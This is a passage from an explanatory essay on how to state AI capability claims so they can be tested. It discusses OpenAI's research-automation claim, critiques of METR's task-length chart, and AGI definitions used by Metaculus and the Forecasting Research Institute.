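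This is much better than "PhD-level", because it specifies the kind of task, its length and the role of people. But the definition doesn't give a success rate or limit how much help counts as direction. OpenAI also took the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

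That figure doesn't refute the claim, because the definition allows human direction and covers longer tasks. The figure also leaves out failures, so a reader can't use it alone to work out how often the system would finish a new task unaided. For example, if the system succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks and more than half of those successes needed help, it completed fewer than 30 of the 100 alone.

A testable version might be: "The system completes at least 50 of 100 tasks, in the judgement of outside researchers, with no more than an hour of human help per task. The tasks are drawn at random from those that OpenAI's researchers assigned in October, and each would take a skilled researcher two to five days." OpenAI could choose different numbers, but the claim would need some numbers to be testable.

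Testing models on real work matters because the results may differ from those on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in actual research than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the length of research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. That is plausible, although researchers may also have given the models messier work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Drawing tasks at random from each month's work wouldn't remove that effect, so a comparison over time should also include some tasks that stay the same.

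### Two definitions for forecasters

Forecasters need precise definitions because someone eventually has to decide who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. To qualify, a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award;
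- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

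In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected this to happen in August 2028. The criteria are mostly clear, and a system that fails any of them does not qualify. But some are out of date. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, and a company that trains on much of the web can hardly show that its data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore get a perfect score in the SAT's mathematics section and still not qualify. The forecast date reflects both how capable AI will be and whether anyone will bother to build and document a system that meets these conditions.

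The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This gives a clear comparison group and a high threshold, and it doesn't depend on tests that may go out of date. But it doesn't specify which tasks represent each occupation, and a system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fall short if it was only average at running a school.

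The institute asked its expert panel whether, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so a majority of the experts would in effect decide whether AGI had arrived. The median answer was an 80% chance, and the median year, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, was 2050. A vote can settle cases that nobody foresaw in 2026, but panellists could apply the definition differently. These dates and the one on Metaculus are forecasts of two very different events.

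### Are precise claims too narrow to be useful?

A fair objection to precise claims is that they can become so narrow that people stop caring about the answer, and so tied to one moment that they soon go out of date. The Metaculus question illustrates this. The claim about Model M covers 300 questions and one version of one model, but a hospital or a school wants to know something much broader.

Several narrow claims can support a broader one if the testers choose tasks that represent it. Someone who wants to claim that a model is "useful to biologists" could test it on exam questions, recent papers and real laboratory plans, and report each result separately. The broad claim would still be partly a matter of judgement, but readers could see which parts of it had evidence. Ability scales may eventually also help by predicting how a model will do on tasks outside the test.

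A claim that goes out of date is less of a problem if it includes a date. Iacono doesn't recommend repeating every study after every release. How much to repeat should depend on how quickly the claim is likely to change, how much is at stake and how widely people will apply it. For an error pattern, retesting a few typical failures and the cases closest to the threshold may be enough.

The template makes such updates easier, since a tester can keep the conditions and change only the model version. The questions need more care because companies can train models on any task that a program can mark, and after a few rounds the scores may rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. In the Model M test, the organisers could keep 100 of the 300 questions secret for the next version and write 200 new ones, then check whether the two sets were still equally hard.
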